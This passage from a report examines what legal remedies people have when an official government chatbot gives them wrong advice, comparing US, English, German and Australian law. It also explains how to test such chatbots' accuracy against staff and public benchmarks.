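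Cancelling a penalty still leaves most of the bill. Suppose a self-employed photographer takes a deduction on the assistant's advice and underpays by $6,000. The usual penalty is 20%, or $1,200. If the IRS cancels it, she still owes the $6,000 plus interest. The rule for cancelling interest is narrower. In *Matto v. Commissioner*, decided on 21 July 2026, a couple said an IRS agent had told them by phone that they would owe no interest. The Tax Court turned them down because they could not show an unreasonable error or delay by the IRS, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Limitations of Interest Abatement Claims Under I.R.C. § 6404(e)(1)* and CPA Practice Advisor. The couple had already paid more than $37,000 in extra tax without dispute.

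In 2026, the IRS is replacing its penalty waiver for first-time offenders with an automatic exemption for taxpayers with a good compliance record, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Introduces Automatic Exemption from Penalty Process, Phases Out First Time Abate*. Some people may therefore avoid penalties without having to argue that they relied on wrong advice. The old waiver covered failures such as filing or paying late. If the exemption has the same scope, it will help someone who got the wrong deadline from a chatbot, but not the photographer.

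### The proposal to protect chatbot users from penalties

Blank and Osofsky, the law professors who found errors in the tax assistant, recommended a firmer rule, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). Agencies would be bound by their automated guidance at least far enough to protect people from penalties when they reasonably rely on it. For taxes, they suggested that the Treasury could let taxpayers defend a position by citing the assistant's answer, provided they disclosed that answer when they filed. Alternatively, it could add the assistant's answers to the list of sources that taxpayers can cite to avoid a penalty for disregarding the rules.

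Their main argument is about fairness between taxpayers. Someone who pays a tax adviser can often avoid a penalty by showing that she relied on expert advice, while someone who uses the government's free tool has no such assurance. People who use the free tool are on average poorer and less able to spot a mistake. Some are also more likely to be audited. In the 2017 tax year, the IRS audited 1% of returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns.

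There is also evidence that many people think they are already protected. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) surveyed 2,191 US adults, after excluding those who failed attention checks. Each read about a taxpayer who had consulted the IRS in one of four situations, and was shown the text of a real IRS publication, screenshots of the tax assistant, or an invented phone conversation with a helpline. Depending on the group, 29% to 95% understood the guidance in a way that was at least potentially wrong. In every group, more than half of those people were very or extremely confident.

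In the two situations where the guidance was too generous, 41% and 48% of respondents predicted that the taxpayer would face no penalty. They may have been right, because a taxpayer can sometimes avoid one by showing reasonable cause. But taxpayers can't count on that when they file. Respondents were also judging an imaginary taxpayer's risk rather than their own.

When professors Blank and Osofsky interviewed agency officials, many showed little concern because they believed that the public was not relying on automated guidance, or should not be. They regarded it as just "information", according to *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* in The Regulatory Review. This view is hard to reconcile with how agencies promote their tools. An IRS help page tells people to use the tax assistant to "find reliable answers to your tax questions".

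A serious objection to a reliance defence is that people could abuse it. A taxpayer who has taken a doubtful deduction could run the tool with different facts until it gave a favourable answer, then claim to have relied on that answer. Blank and Osofsky reply that she would still have to show that she acted reasonably and in good faith. If the tool is a decision tree, a record of everything she entered would also help to expose the abuse. A language model is easier to abuse because it can give different answers to the same question and users can steer it with leading questions. The record would then need to show the whole conversation and its date. Agencies could provide this without identifying anyone, for example by giving each transcript a reference number that the user can quote later.

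Cost is a weaker objection here than it was in *Richmond*. Waiving a penalty takes no money out of the Treasury, and the government still collects the tax. The defence might make some people less careful, but they would still risk a bill for tax and interest.

Congress has accepted similar defences elsewhere. An employer can rely in good faith on an opinion letter from the Labor Department about overtime pay, even if the letter went to another employer in the same position, according to The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*. In job discrimination cases, the U.S. Code protects anyone who followed a written interpretation or opinion of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, even if a court later finds it wrong. People who rely in good faith on the Federal Reserve Board's interpretations have a comparable defence. By contrast, if staff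 of the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, say in a letter that they will not recommend action, that letter gives no protection against later enforcement.

These defences work because people know in advance which documents count, and because agency lawyers have normally reviewed them. An agency could treat scripted chatbot answers the same way once its lawyers had approved them. Promising to honour every answer from a language model would be much riskier. A sensible first step would be to offer the defence for scripted answers and for generated answers on a few well-tested subjects.

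### What ACUS recommended instead

ACUS commissioned Blank and Osofsky's study and adopted 20 recommendations in June 2022, but not the one that would have bound agencies on penalties. Three paragraphs of its final text deal with reliance:

- Paragraph 18: Agencies should let users obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time.
- Paragraph 19: Agencies should consider whether, and when, good-faith reliance on automated guidance should be a defence against a penalty or other consequences, and should prominently announce their position.
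- Paragraph 20: An agency that believes it can depart from what its tool told someone, including when it imposes penalties, should prominently announce this to users and include it in the written record.

The stronger proposal was gone by April 2022, when a draft that ACUS staff prepared for a committee asked agencies only to "consider" a defence. Most of the later changes concerned disclosure. The draft of paragraph 20 covered only cases where an agency departed from its guidance in a later investigation or hearing. In *Comment from Public Member Jack Beermann on Automated Legal Guidance*, Beermann (2022) pointed out that the principle might apply in other contexts, and the final version has no such limit. He also asked ACUS to separate the quality of guidance from whether it binds the agency, since the draft mixed the two. The distinction matters because better testing means a chatbot misleads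 fewer people, but it doesn't help those who are still misled.

Even the modest duties met some resistance. Jeffrey Lubbers, a special counsel to ACUS, wanted to add "when feasible", apparently to the paragraph on written records. He worried that the requirement might discourage agencies from using these tools, and noted that the professors' report gave no example of an agency that already kept such records. ACUS did not add the words. A button that saves the conversation is a small addition to a chatbot, so his concern seems exaggerated, at least for new tools.

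Of the three recommendations, the record helps users most, because they need it for almost every claim described here. The announcement is less clearly a benefit. A user who reads that the agency may depart from its answers is better informed and may check them. If she doesn't, the agency can use the announcement to argue that her reliance was unreasonable, which weakens her case under both the due process rule and the reasonable cause rule. An agency that follows paragraph 20 but decides against offering a defence under paragraph 19 would therefore comply fully with ACUS's recommendations while worsening its users' legal position.

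ACUS advises agencies but cannot make them do any of this. Osofsky said in late 2025 that some agencies had since improved their disclaimers and record-keeping, but that users still could not rely on automated answers to avoid penalties. In *Individualized Guidance* (2024), a recommendation about written replies to individual requests, ACUS asked agencies to develop policies on how they provide and apply such guidance. An agency could use such a policy to state which of its chatbot's answers, if any, it will stand by.

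Penalty relief would also not help people who received an answer that was too strict. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that she cannot claim a tax credit, she pays too much tax but faces no penalty, so she needs the credit itself. Cauble notes that if she discovers the mistake after the deadline for amending her return, she cannot get more time by showing that she relied on the guidance.

### Holding an authority to its promise

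England comes closer to giving people what an authority told them they would get, because the doctrine of legitimate expectation lets a court hold a public authority to a clear promise or settled practice. Judges developed the test for individual advice in a tax case, *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), in which investors said the tax authority had agreed to treat gains on certain bonds as capital rather than income. A taxpayer must put "all his cards face upwards on the table", which means describing the transaction in full, making it plain that he wants a considered ruling, and saying how he intends to use it. The authority's statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The investors lost because they had not met these conditions.

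*R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999) shows what a successful claimant can get. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, had agreed to move from a hospital to a new care facility because the health authority promised her and a few other patients that it would be their home for life. Five years later the authority decided to close the facility. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. It stressed that the promise mattered greatly to the residents, that there were few of them, and that keeping it would cost the authority only money.

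A chatbot's answer is much further from this than it looks. Its wording may well be clear and unqualified, since language models often write that way. But a typical user types only one or two sentences, which are unlikely to disclose all the relevant facts, and no official considers her question before she gets a reply. If the operator warns that answers may be wrong, as GOV.UK Chat does, the court could treat the warning as a relevant qualification. The number of users would also count against her, because honouring a promise to a handful of residents is manageable, but a chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to thousands of people.

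A more basic limit is that an authority cannot normally be held to a promise it had no power to make. When a chatbot misstates who qualifies for a benefit that Parliament has defined, the court will usually apply the statute. Legitimate expectation helps mostly where the authority has some discretion, for example over a grant, a late application or how it enforces a rule. Justices White and Blackmun drew a similar distinction in *Richmond*.

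English courts have been more willing to stop a punishment. In *Postermobile plc v Brent London Borough Council* (1997), planning officers told an advertising company that it did not need consent for a temporary display. The council then prosecuted the company for displaying it without consent, and the court held that the prosecution was an abuse of process. The reasoning is close to that of *Raley*, and a case about a chatbot's answer on a council's own rules would be a good test of how far that reasoning extends.

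Under German law, an authority's assurance that it will issue a particular decision is binding only if the competent authority gave it in writing. A chat message is unlikely to count because of the formal requirements for electronic documents. The law is more generous once the authority has acted on its mistake. An authority generally cannot take back an unlawful award of money if the recipient trusted the award and has already spent the money, unless she gave false information or should plainly have seen the error. The home-care nonprofit in *Heckler* would have had a far better argument under this rule than under American law, as would the woman whose housing payment the agency wants back.

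Germany's social courts have also developed a remedy for people who miss a benefit because of bad advice. If a benefits office fails in its duty to advise someone properly and she applies too late, the office must treat her as if it had advised her correctly, as far as the law allows. She does not have to prove that any official was careless, so the remedy suits chatbot errors better than the US law on misinformation from Social Security staff does. It would not give her a benefit she never qualified for, but it could save a late claim if a chatbot had wrongly told her not to apply.

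### Compensation without a lawsuit

Under Australia's Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration, many federal agencies can pay people for losses the agencies caused, even though they have no legal duty to do so. Defective administration includes giving advice that was, in all the circumstances, incorrect or ambiguous. It also includes an unreasonable failure to follow procedures or to have suitable ones.

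Suppose an agency's chatbot tells a man he does not need a permit, and he pays for a delivery that he then has to cancel. He would apply to the agency, explain what the chatbot told him and prove his loss. The agency would ask whether the answer was wrong, whether it caused the loss, and whether he could have avoided some of it. If it accepted the claim, it would aim to put him in the position he would have been in with correct advice.

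The definition focuses on the advice, not on an official's carelessness, so a chatbot's answer should qualify fairly easily. The scheme's weakness is that payment is discretionary and the agency judges its own mistake. A disappointed applicant can complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can recommend a payment but not order one. The scheme also does not cover state or local governments.

The United Kingdom relies more on its ombudsmen, who can recommend compensation for poor administration, including misleading advice. Governments usually accept these recommendations but do not have to. In March 2024 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman recommended payments to women whom the government had not properly told about a rise in their pension age, but in December the government refused to pay. This remedy is less dependable when many people are affected, as they can be when a chatbot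 gives wrong advice.

In Germany, people can sue the state when an official carelessly breaches a duty owed to them, and courts have long held that officials owe people correct, clear and complete information. A chatbot user would probably argue that staff were careless to release the tool untested or to leave a known error uncorrected.

American claimants rarely have similar safeguards. Many states, like the federal government, protect their public bodies from misrepresentation claims. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, and lawyers for public bodies have taken an interest in it, as in LCW's *AB 316* (2025). But it is unlikely to change much for public bodies, because they are generally liable only where a statute provides for it, and a separate California statute makes them immune when their employees misrepresent something.

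### The shop that refused cash

Suppose a café owner in New York asked the city's chatbot in February 2024 whether she could stop taking cash, and it said yes. She spent $400 on new signs and a smaller counter. A customer then complained, and the city fined her $1,000, the maximum for a first violation. She wants the city to cancel the fine, let her stay cashless and refund the $400. The table also shows what might happen to her under rules that New York does not have.

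| Route | The $1,000 fine | Staying cashless | The $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process | Possibly cancelled | No | No |
| Federal tax rules | No help, since they cover only federal tax penalties | No | No |
| Blank and Osofsky's proposal, if the city adopted it | Cancelled if her reliance was reasonable | No | No |
| English law | Probably cancelled as an abuse of process | No | Perhaps, if an ombudsman recommended it |
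| German law | Probably cancelled | No | Perhaps, if she proved carelessness |
| A city scheme like Australia's | Perhaps refunded | No | Probably, at the city's discretion |

(The German result on the fine follows from a rule that excuses people who could not have avoided their mistake about the law. Courts often accept information from the responsible authority as such an excuse.)

None of these routes would let her stay cashless. The city passed the law to protect customers without bank accounts, and they should not lose that protection because a chatbot misinformed a café owner.

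Due process is her best argument in New York. The same city gave the advice, made the rule and imposed the fine, and it had told business owners that the chatbot would help them avoid violations. The city would reply that this was a civil fine, that its law was clear and public, and that the page carried a warning about occasional errors. A hearing officer at the city's administrative tribunal would probably hear the case first and might be reluctant to decide a constitutional question, so she might have to go to court to contest a $1,000 fine, which few people would do.

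Her chances also depend on when she asked. If she had asked in May 2024, she would have seen the city's stronger warning. Newspapers had reported this error by then. A judge could easily conclude that a careful owner would have looked up the rule.

No matter when she asked the chatbot, she would need a screenshot of the exchange, because the city kept no record of who had asked what. If she had one, the practical course would be to show it at the hearing and ask for a lower fine. The law sets a maximum fine rather than a fixed amount, but the city's own penalty schedule may leave the hearing officer little room to reduce it.

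The $400 is harder to recover. Under New York law, a city is not liable for careless acts that involve official discretion. For routine acts, it is liable only if it owed the claimant a special duty, beyond what it owes the public. The state's highest court confirmed this in *McLean v. City of New York* (2009). It rejected a claim over a baby who was badly hurt in the care of a childminder whose registration the city should not have renewed. To prove a special duty based on the city's conduct towards her, the owner would have to show that the city took on a duty to act for her, knew that failing to act could harm her and dealt with her directly, and that she reasonably relied on it.

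Unlike many claimants, she can point to a direct conversation. But it was with software, and answering a general question falls short of promising to look after her interests. She would also normally have only 90 days to notify the city of her claim. She would probably lose, and the lawyer would cost more than the signs.

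## Testing how often an official chatbot is wrong

The café owner would not have bought new signs if New York had found out before launch that its chatbot was wrong about cash. An operator needs to know how often its chatbot is wrong on each kind of question people ask, and whether its staff would do better on the same questions. A few good answers in a demonstration could not have revealed the mistake about cash, and neither could one accuracy figure for the whole chatbot.

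### How to run a test

Much of the work in a good test comes before the chatbot answers anything:

1. Collect real questions from chat logs, phone calls and website searches, and remove personal details. Keep the spelling mistakes and the follow-up questions.
2. Sort the questions by topic and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Then pick questions at random within each group.
3. Ask experts to write the correct answers from the governing rule before they see the chatbot's. They should list the facts that a good answer must include and note the date from which the rule applies.
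4. Put each question to the version of the chatbot that the public uses, more than once.
5. Have experts grade whether each answer is correct and, separately, whether it leaves out anything that would change what the user does.
6. Put the same questions to staff, ideally through anonymous calls, and grade their answers in the same way.
7. Repeat the test whenever the rules, the documents or the model changes, and include some new questions each time.

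The correct answers should come from the rule itself because the operator's own web pages may be wrong. The Government Digital Service checks the facts in GOV.UK Chat's answers against GOV.UK. That is a good way to catch a model that distorts a page, but a chatbot that accurately repeats an outdated page would pass. When the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested AI Answers, a chatbot for Canadian federal websites, the employment department staff who graded the answers found that their own site had outdated instructions for submitting forms.

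Grading omissions separately can change the result a lot. In the second AI Answers trial, experts found errors in 5% of the answers but rated only 80.5% as fully correct and useful. About one answer in seven therefore contained no error but still fell short. Some of these shortcomings are harmless, such as a link to a general page when the user needed a specific form. Others are as bad as an error. If an answer explains how to apply for a permit but leaves out the deadline, the applicant can miss it and fail to get the permit.

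Asking each question more than once matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question, as The Markup's staff found when they asked New York's chatbot about housing vouchers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single try will miss the problem 90% of the time. A tester would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the wrong answer. That is too many to run for every question, but reasonable for a few dozen where a mistake could do serious harm.

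Old test results also become less useful when the chatbot changes. In late 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency expanded its new chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, according to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). An accuracy figure from before the expansion would be of little use for judging answers based on the added pages. The AI Answers team faced a more sudden change when the government announced its budget on 4 November 2025. The team added instructions on the budget within the hour and tested questions as soon as the official pages went up. It reported that every public question about the announcement got a clear and accurate answer.

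Developers should not see all the test questions. If they fix the chatbot's answer to each question it failed and run the same list again, the score will rise even if the chatbot is no better at answering other questions. The Government Digital Service avoids fixes aimed at single questions because GOV.UK covers too many topics for them to work at scale.

### How many questions are enough

GOV.UK Chat saves users from searching through 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). No test can cover every question people might ask about that much guidance, so the operator has to estimate the error rate from a sample of questions.

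If a chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of a perfect score is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which statisticians usually treat as the limit of what chance can plausibly explain. A 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong answers in a million conversations with one answer each.

The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three: after n questions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples, so this table gives exact figures:

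| Random questions answered without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong answers in a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 170,000 |
| 91 | 3.2% | 32,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The top two rows match the short and long lists of test questions for Alaska's probate chatbot. The team chose those questions deliberately rather than at random, so the calculation doesn't strictly apply to them. It still gives a fair idea of how little a perfect score on 16 questions would prove.

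Errors in the sample raise the upper limit on the true error rate. One error in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and three errors with up to about 2.6%. The true rate may be much lower, but someone deciding whether to release a chatbot should consider the upper limit as well as the observed rate.

Canada's tax chatbot answered more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). At an error rate of 1%, about 6,600 of those answers would have been wrong.

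A purely random sample also contains very few of the questions that matter most. If 5% of the questions to a city's chatbot concern legal duties, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the chatbot got all 15 right, its error rate on legal duties could be as high as 18%. The operator should therefore test more of these questions than their share of the traffic would suggest, then weight the results to get an overall figure. An imaginary test with 300 questions on each topic might look like this:

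| Topic | Share of all questions | Errors in the test | Error rate | Wrong answers in a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an office or form | 80% | 6 of 300 | 2% | 16,000 |
| Fees and deadlines | 15% | 15 of 300 | 5% | 7,500 |
| Legal duties | 5% | 60 of 300 | 20% | 10,000 |

The weighted error rate is 3.35%, so the city could truthfully advertise almost 97% accuracy even though one in five answers about legal duties was wrong. New York's technology office said its chatbot was more than 95% accurate. Even if the auditors had accepted that figure, a restaurant owner could not have used it to judge whether to trust an answer about tips.

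### Why satisfaction surveys do not measure accuracy

Blank and Osofsky found US agencies relying on satisfaction surveys, which are cheap and can show whether an answer was clear and quick. But users who don't know the rule can't tell whether the answer was correct. Some GOV.UK Chat users told the Government Digital Service that an answer could be inaccurate only if they had asked the question badly.

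User satisfaction can depend little on accuracy, as GOV.UK Chat's own figures show. When the designers first tested it in late 2023, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Yet the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). By the later app pilot, accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, so the share of inaccurate answers had more than halved. Users were about as satisfied as before, with 73% finding the answers useful and 64% satisfied.

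Another reason not to rely on the surveys is that they were small. The Government Digital Service had 157 responses in 2023, and it lists only 45 for the app study. With 45 responses, a satisfaction rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In testing, only a simulated increase in speed raised satisfaction, so an operator that judged its chatbot by satisfaction might well choose a faster but less accurate model.

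In the AI Answers trials, accuracy and satisfaction moved in opposite directions:

| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

Better answers probably did not annoy people. The first trial recruited users from a sign-in page, while the third drew many from pages about employment insurance and public service pay, where the questions were more complex. Some users may also have disliked the rule rather than the answer. Someone who is correctly told that they do not qualify for a benefit is unlikely to give a "thumbs up".

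Phone lines have the same problem. Canada's tax agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) points out that the surveys covered less than 2% of answered calls. They also left out callers who never got through.

Other routine statistics are also poor substitutes for testing accuracy. The IRS counts a live chat with an employee as resolved if the employee answers the question or refers the taxpayer to another part of the agency, so a wrong answer would count as a success. TIGTA found that the IRS unit that collects overdue tax had no performance measures for its chatbot or live chat. The unit's reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. Officials had nevertheless credited chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines, and the IRS made live chat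 permanent in June 2025 without assessing its accuracy.

### Tests of chatbots in public use

The GOV.UK Chat pilots are among the most thorough public tests of an official chatbot. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. In the web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, and in the app pilot the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. The Government Digital Service used both subject experts and automated tools to reach its figure of 90%.

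GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, then out of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got none. An operator can raise accuracy by letting the chatbot answer fewer questions, so a report should always give both the accuracy and the share of questions answered. The 90% is also an average across all topics, so it could hide lower accuracy on one subject, as in the imaginary city.

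AI Answers has the higher accuracy figure, at 96.7%, but the two governments used different standards, so we can't tell from these figures which chatbot is better. The British assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The Canadian category of fully correct and useful answers may be closer to that, and only 80.5% of answers reached it in the second trial. The Canadian sample was reasonably large, at 1,155 answers in the third trial, although an automated system graded 174 of them by comparing similar answers to similar questions.

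In a much smaller test, the Auditor General's staff asked Charlie, the older chatbot of Canada's tax agency, six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie got two right, while publicly available AI tools got five of the six right. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency launched Charlie in February 2020 and described it at the time as still learning.

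Six questions are too few to establish an accuracy rate. Two correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and five out of six with anything from about 36% to almost 100%. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between Charlie and the other tools could be luck. The test is still evidence that Charlie is unreliable, because a chatbot that was 90% accurate on questions like these would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of making four or more mistakes in six. A very small test can therefore give good evidence that a chatbot is bad, but never that it is safe.

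### How often staff are wrong

An error rate of 10% sounds poor until one asks what would happen if people phoned instead. The best evidence comes from the same Canadian audit. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency and asked general questions that did not concern anyone's account. They also graded recordings of real calls:

| Subject | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded general questions: complete |
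|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 80% |

The staff did much better on the recorded calls, which may mean that the auditors' questions were harder than what most callers ask. This is a good reason to test with real questions, but the evidence from the recordings is weak. The auditors graded 51 calls on each subject, and only about a fifth of the agency's calls are general, so each percentage is probably based on about ten calls.

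In two of the three subjects, staff answered questions about the caller's own account more accurately than general questions. Their answers to account questions were accurate 93% of the time on individual taxes and 98% on benefits, but only 71% on business taxes, below the 80% for general questions. The call centre's overall accuracy is therefore a poor benchmark for a chatbot that gives only general information, because it includes account questions that the chatbot can't answer.

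Since 2019 the agency had reported much higher rates, over 87% for accuracy and call quality, based on its own reviewers' grades. The auditors checked a sample of 51 of those reviews and found that the reviewers had missed many gaps. The reviewers had rated every business tax call as accurate and complete, but the auditors judged only 90% of them accurate and 50% complete. In one case a reviewer had checked a single response and passed the whole call, although the other responses were wrong. Anyone who grades a chatbot's long answers could make the same mistake, so graders should check each claim.

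Lack of training does not fully explain the errors. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported an agency official as saying that agents spend two to 13 weeks in a classroom before they take calls. But the agency based only 9% of an agent's performance score on giving accurate and complete answers, and 45% on handling calls quickly and keeping to the schedule. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada therefore measured the performance of one badly managed call centre, which is a low standard for judging a chatbot.

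US figures on staff are harder to use because they mix wrong answers with other failures. Bramwell (2026), in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, reports that inspectors did not get full assistance on 30 of 91 visits to IRS offices. Some of those visits failed because the office was closed or a guard refused entry, so the 33% failure rate is not a rate of wrong answers.

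In another review, inspectors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines and judged that 52 callers, or 26%, had received poor service. From this they estimated that about 1 million callers were poorly served in three months, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. With 200 calls, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the number could be roughly 760,000 to 1.2 million. Even the low end indicates a serious problem. But poor service includes more than wrong answers, so a call that ended in a correct answer after a long hold could also be rated as poor.

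These rates cannot be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because the questions and standards differ. An operator that wants to know whether its chatbot is better than its staff has to give both the same questions.

### A strict benchmark across three countries

Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) let researchers compare many models on the same material. One is CIVI, a 2026 test by Liu and colleagues. Its 4,097 questions come from 576 official pages, with the same number of pages for each country, level of government and subject area. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two researchers checked every one against its source page and rejected about 6%.

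Each question has eight options, and any number of them can be correct. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. There are 255 possible selections, so random guessing almost always fails. A model that gets seven of the eight options right also scores zero. The researchers chose this rule because a partly correct answer can still mislead someone.

The best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.28%. On a set of 150 of the questions, Gemini scored 77.33%, while five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.67%. Strict scoring understates how accurate both the models and the people are on any single fact. If we make the simplifying assumption that the eight options are independent, Gemini's 78.28% corresponds to judging about 97% of the options correctly, and the volunteers' score to about 99%. By that estimate, Gemini made roughly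 three times as many mistakes as the volunteers.

The volunteers came from the researchers' own networks and were in no hurry, so their results are a poor guide to how call centre staff would do. Still, the results suggest that someone who looks carefully can find most of the answers.

Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, and the researchers suspect this is because local rules are scarcer in the text that models learn from. The gap varied widely between models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 22.5 points worse on local questions than on federal ones and GPT-5.4 scoring 1.9 points better. GPT-5.4 ran searches on 40% of the federal questions and 93% of the local ones, which may explain why its accuracy didn't fall. A city choosing a model should test it on the city's own rules, because a model that does well on federal questions may do worse on local ones.

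The researchers traced 72.1% of the failures to retrieval by giving the model the correct page and asking again. If the answer was still wrong, they attributed the failure to how the model read the page. If it was now right, they checked what the model had done the first time. In 34.5% of all failures it had not searched, and in 37.6% it had searched but missed the page. In roughly another quarter, it had found the page but still answered wrongly.

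A few failures remained even when the model was given the correct page. One concerned an Australian childcare subsidy. To qualify, a child at secondary school must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4's explanation gave these conditions correctly, but the model then selected an option covering every child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision and missed the one for children of 13 or under. A parent who read the explanation closely might still have learned the right rule, so a multiple-choice test can't fully measure what people would learn from a chatbot's prose.

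The scores are dated because developers have released newer models, but the method will probably stay useful for longer. An operator can apply it to questions its chatbot failed to answer correctly, to decide whether to fix the search, the model or the web page.

### A benchmark with written answers

CitizenQuery-UK tests prose answers instead of multiple choice. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. To make the questions sound like ones real people would ask, they based the style on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit. They tested 11 models without a search tool.

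A helper model breaks each answer into separate claims and checks them against the facts in the reference answer. The final score, called F1@K, combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts in the reference answer. It cannot go above 1.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the reference answer contains 8 facts and 6 of the chatbot's 10 claims are supported, precision is 6/10 (0.6), recall is 6/8 (0.75) and the score is about 0.67. The score falls if the chatbot adds a lot of unsupported material, which lowers precision, or says too little, which lowers recall.

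The formula counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts, so an answer could earn full recall with eight true claims about the fee and never mention the deadline. This probably affected the results. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean score, 0.87, although its answers contained almost 17 more claims on average than the reference answers. The reference answers average only about 500 characters, so many of Haiku's claims must have drawn on the same few facts.

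Scores varied widely between questions. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because a minority of its answers scored very badly. This pattern is worse than it looks for an official chatbot, because a user who has received several excellent answers has no reason to suspect the next one.

Every model declined to answer less than 2% of the time. Most of the rates were so low that the refusals could have been errors by the detection software, which wrongly flagged about 1 in 150 valid answers. GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, leaves about 12% of questions within its scope unanswered. An operator can evidently make a chatbot more cautious than the model behind it, and how cautious it should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

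The reference answers are the benchmark's weakest part. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote them from the GOV.UK pages, and the scoring treats each one as correct. Three people checked the same 100 pairs. Even if they had found no mistakes, the error rate could be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper bound under the rule of three), which would mean more than 600 wrong reference answers in the full set. The researchers also adjusted their instructions so that the reference answers would not unnecessarily refer people elsewhere, so a chatbot could lose marks for sensibly telling someone to contact the tax office.

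The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also a small model and one of the 11 under test. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers, but report that its verdicts mostly agreed with people's on a sample of 100 outputs. The scores are therefore probably good enough for a rough comparison between models, but they are not good enough to certify a chatbot that answers people's tax questions.

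Reference answers also go out of date. An operator that reused the benchmark after the government changed a benefit rule would mark the new rule as wrong and the old one as correct.

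## Deciding which questions the chatbot should answer

An operator that knows its chatbot's error rate still has to decide what rate is acceptable. A 5% error rate may be fine for questions about opening hours but far too high for questions about refund deadlines. The acceptable rate also depends on the alternative, which is usually asking a member of staff. That costs money, keeps the user waiting and sometimes produces a wrong answer too.

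### A rule for answering or handing over

Suppose the chatbot has drafted an answer and can either send it or hand the user over to a person. Five quantities decide which is better:

- p is the chance that the chatbot's answer is right.
- B is the benefit of a right answer.
- L is the average loss from a wrong answer.
- H is the cost of a handover.
- e is the staff's error rate.

Sending the answer is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. A handover is worth (1 − e)B − eL − H, because staff can also be wrong and the handover costs H either way. Sending the answer is better when

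1 − p < e + H/(B + L)

The chatbot's error rate may therefore exceed the staff's by at most H/(B + L), a margin that shrinks as the loss grows. Subtracting the right-hand side from 1 gives the confidence threshold. If the estimated probability that the chatbot is right falls below this threshold, it should not answer by itself.

The table uses illustrative values of $5 for B and $8 for H. The loss in the refund question is the $650.88 in damages that Air Canada had to pay, so all amounts are in Canadian dollars.

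| Question | Loss from a wrong answer | Staff error rate | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to claim a bereavement refund | $650.88 | 0% | 98.8% |
| A minor question | $10 | 0% | 47% |
| When to claim a bereavement refund | $650.88 | 5% | 93.8% |

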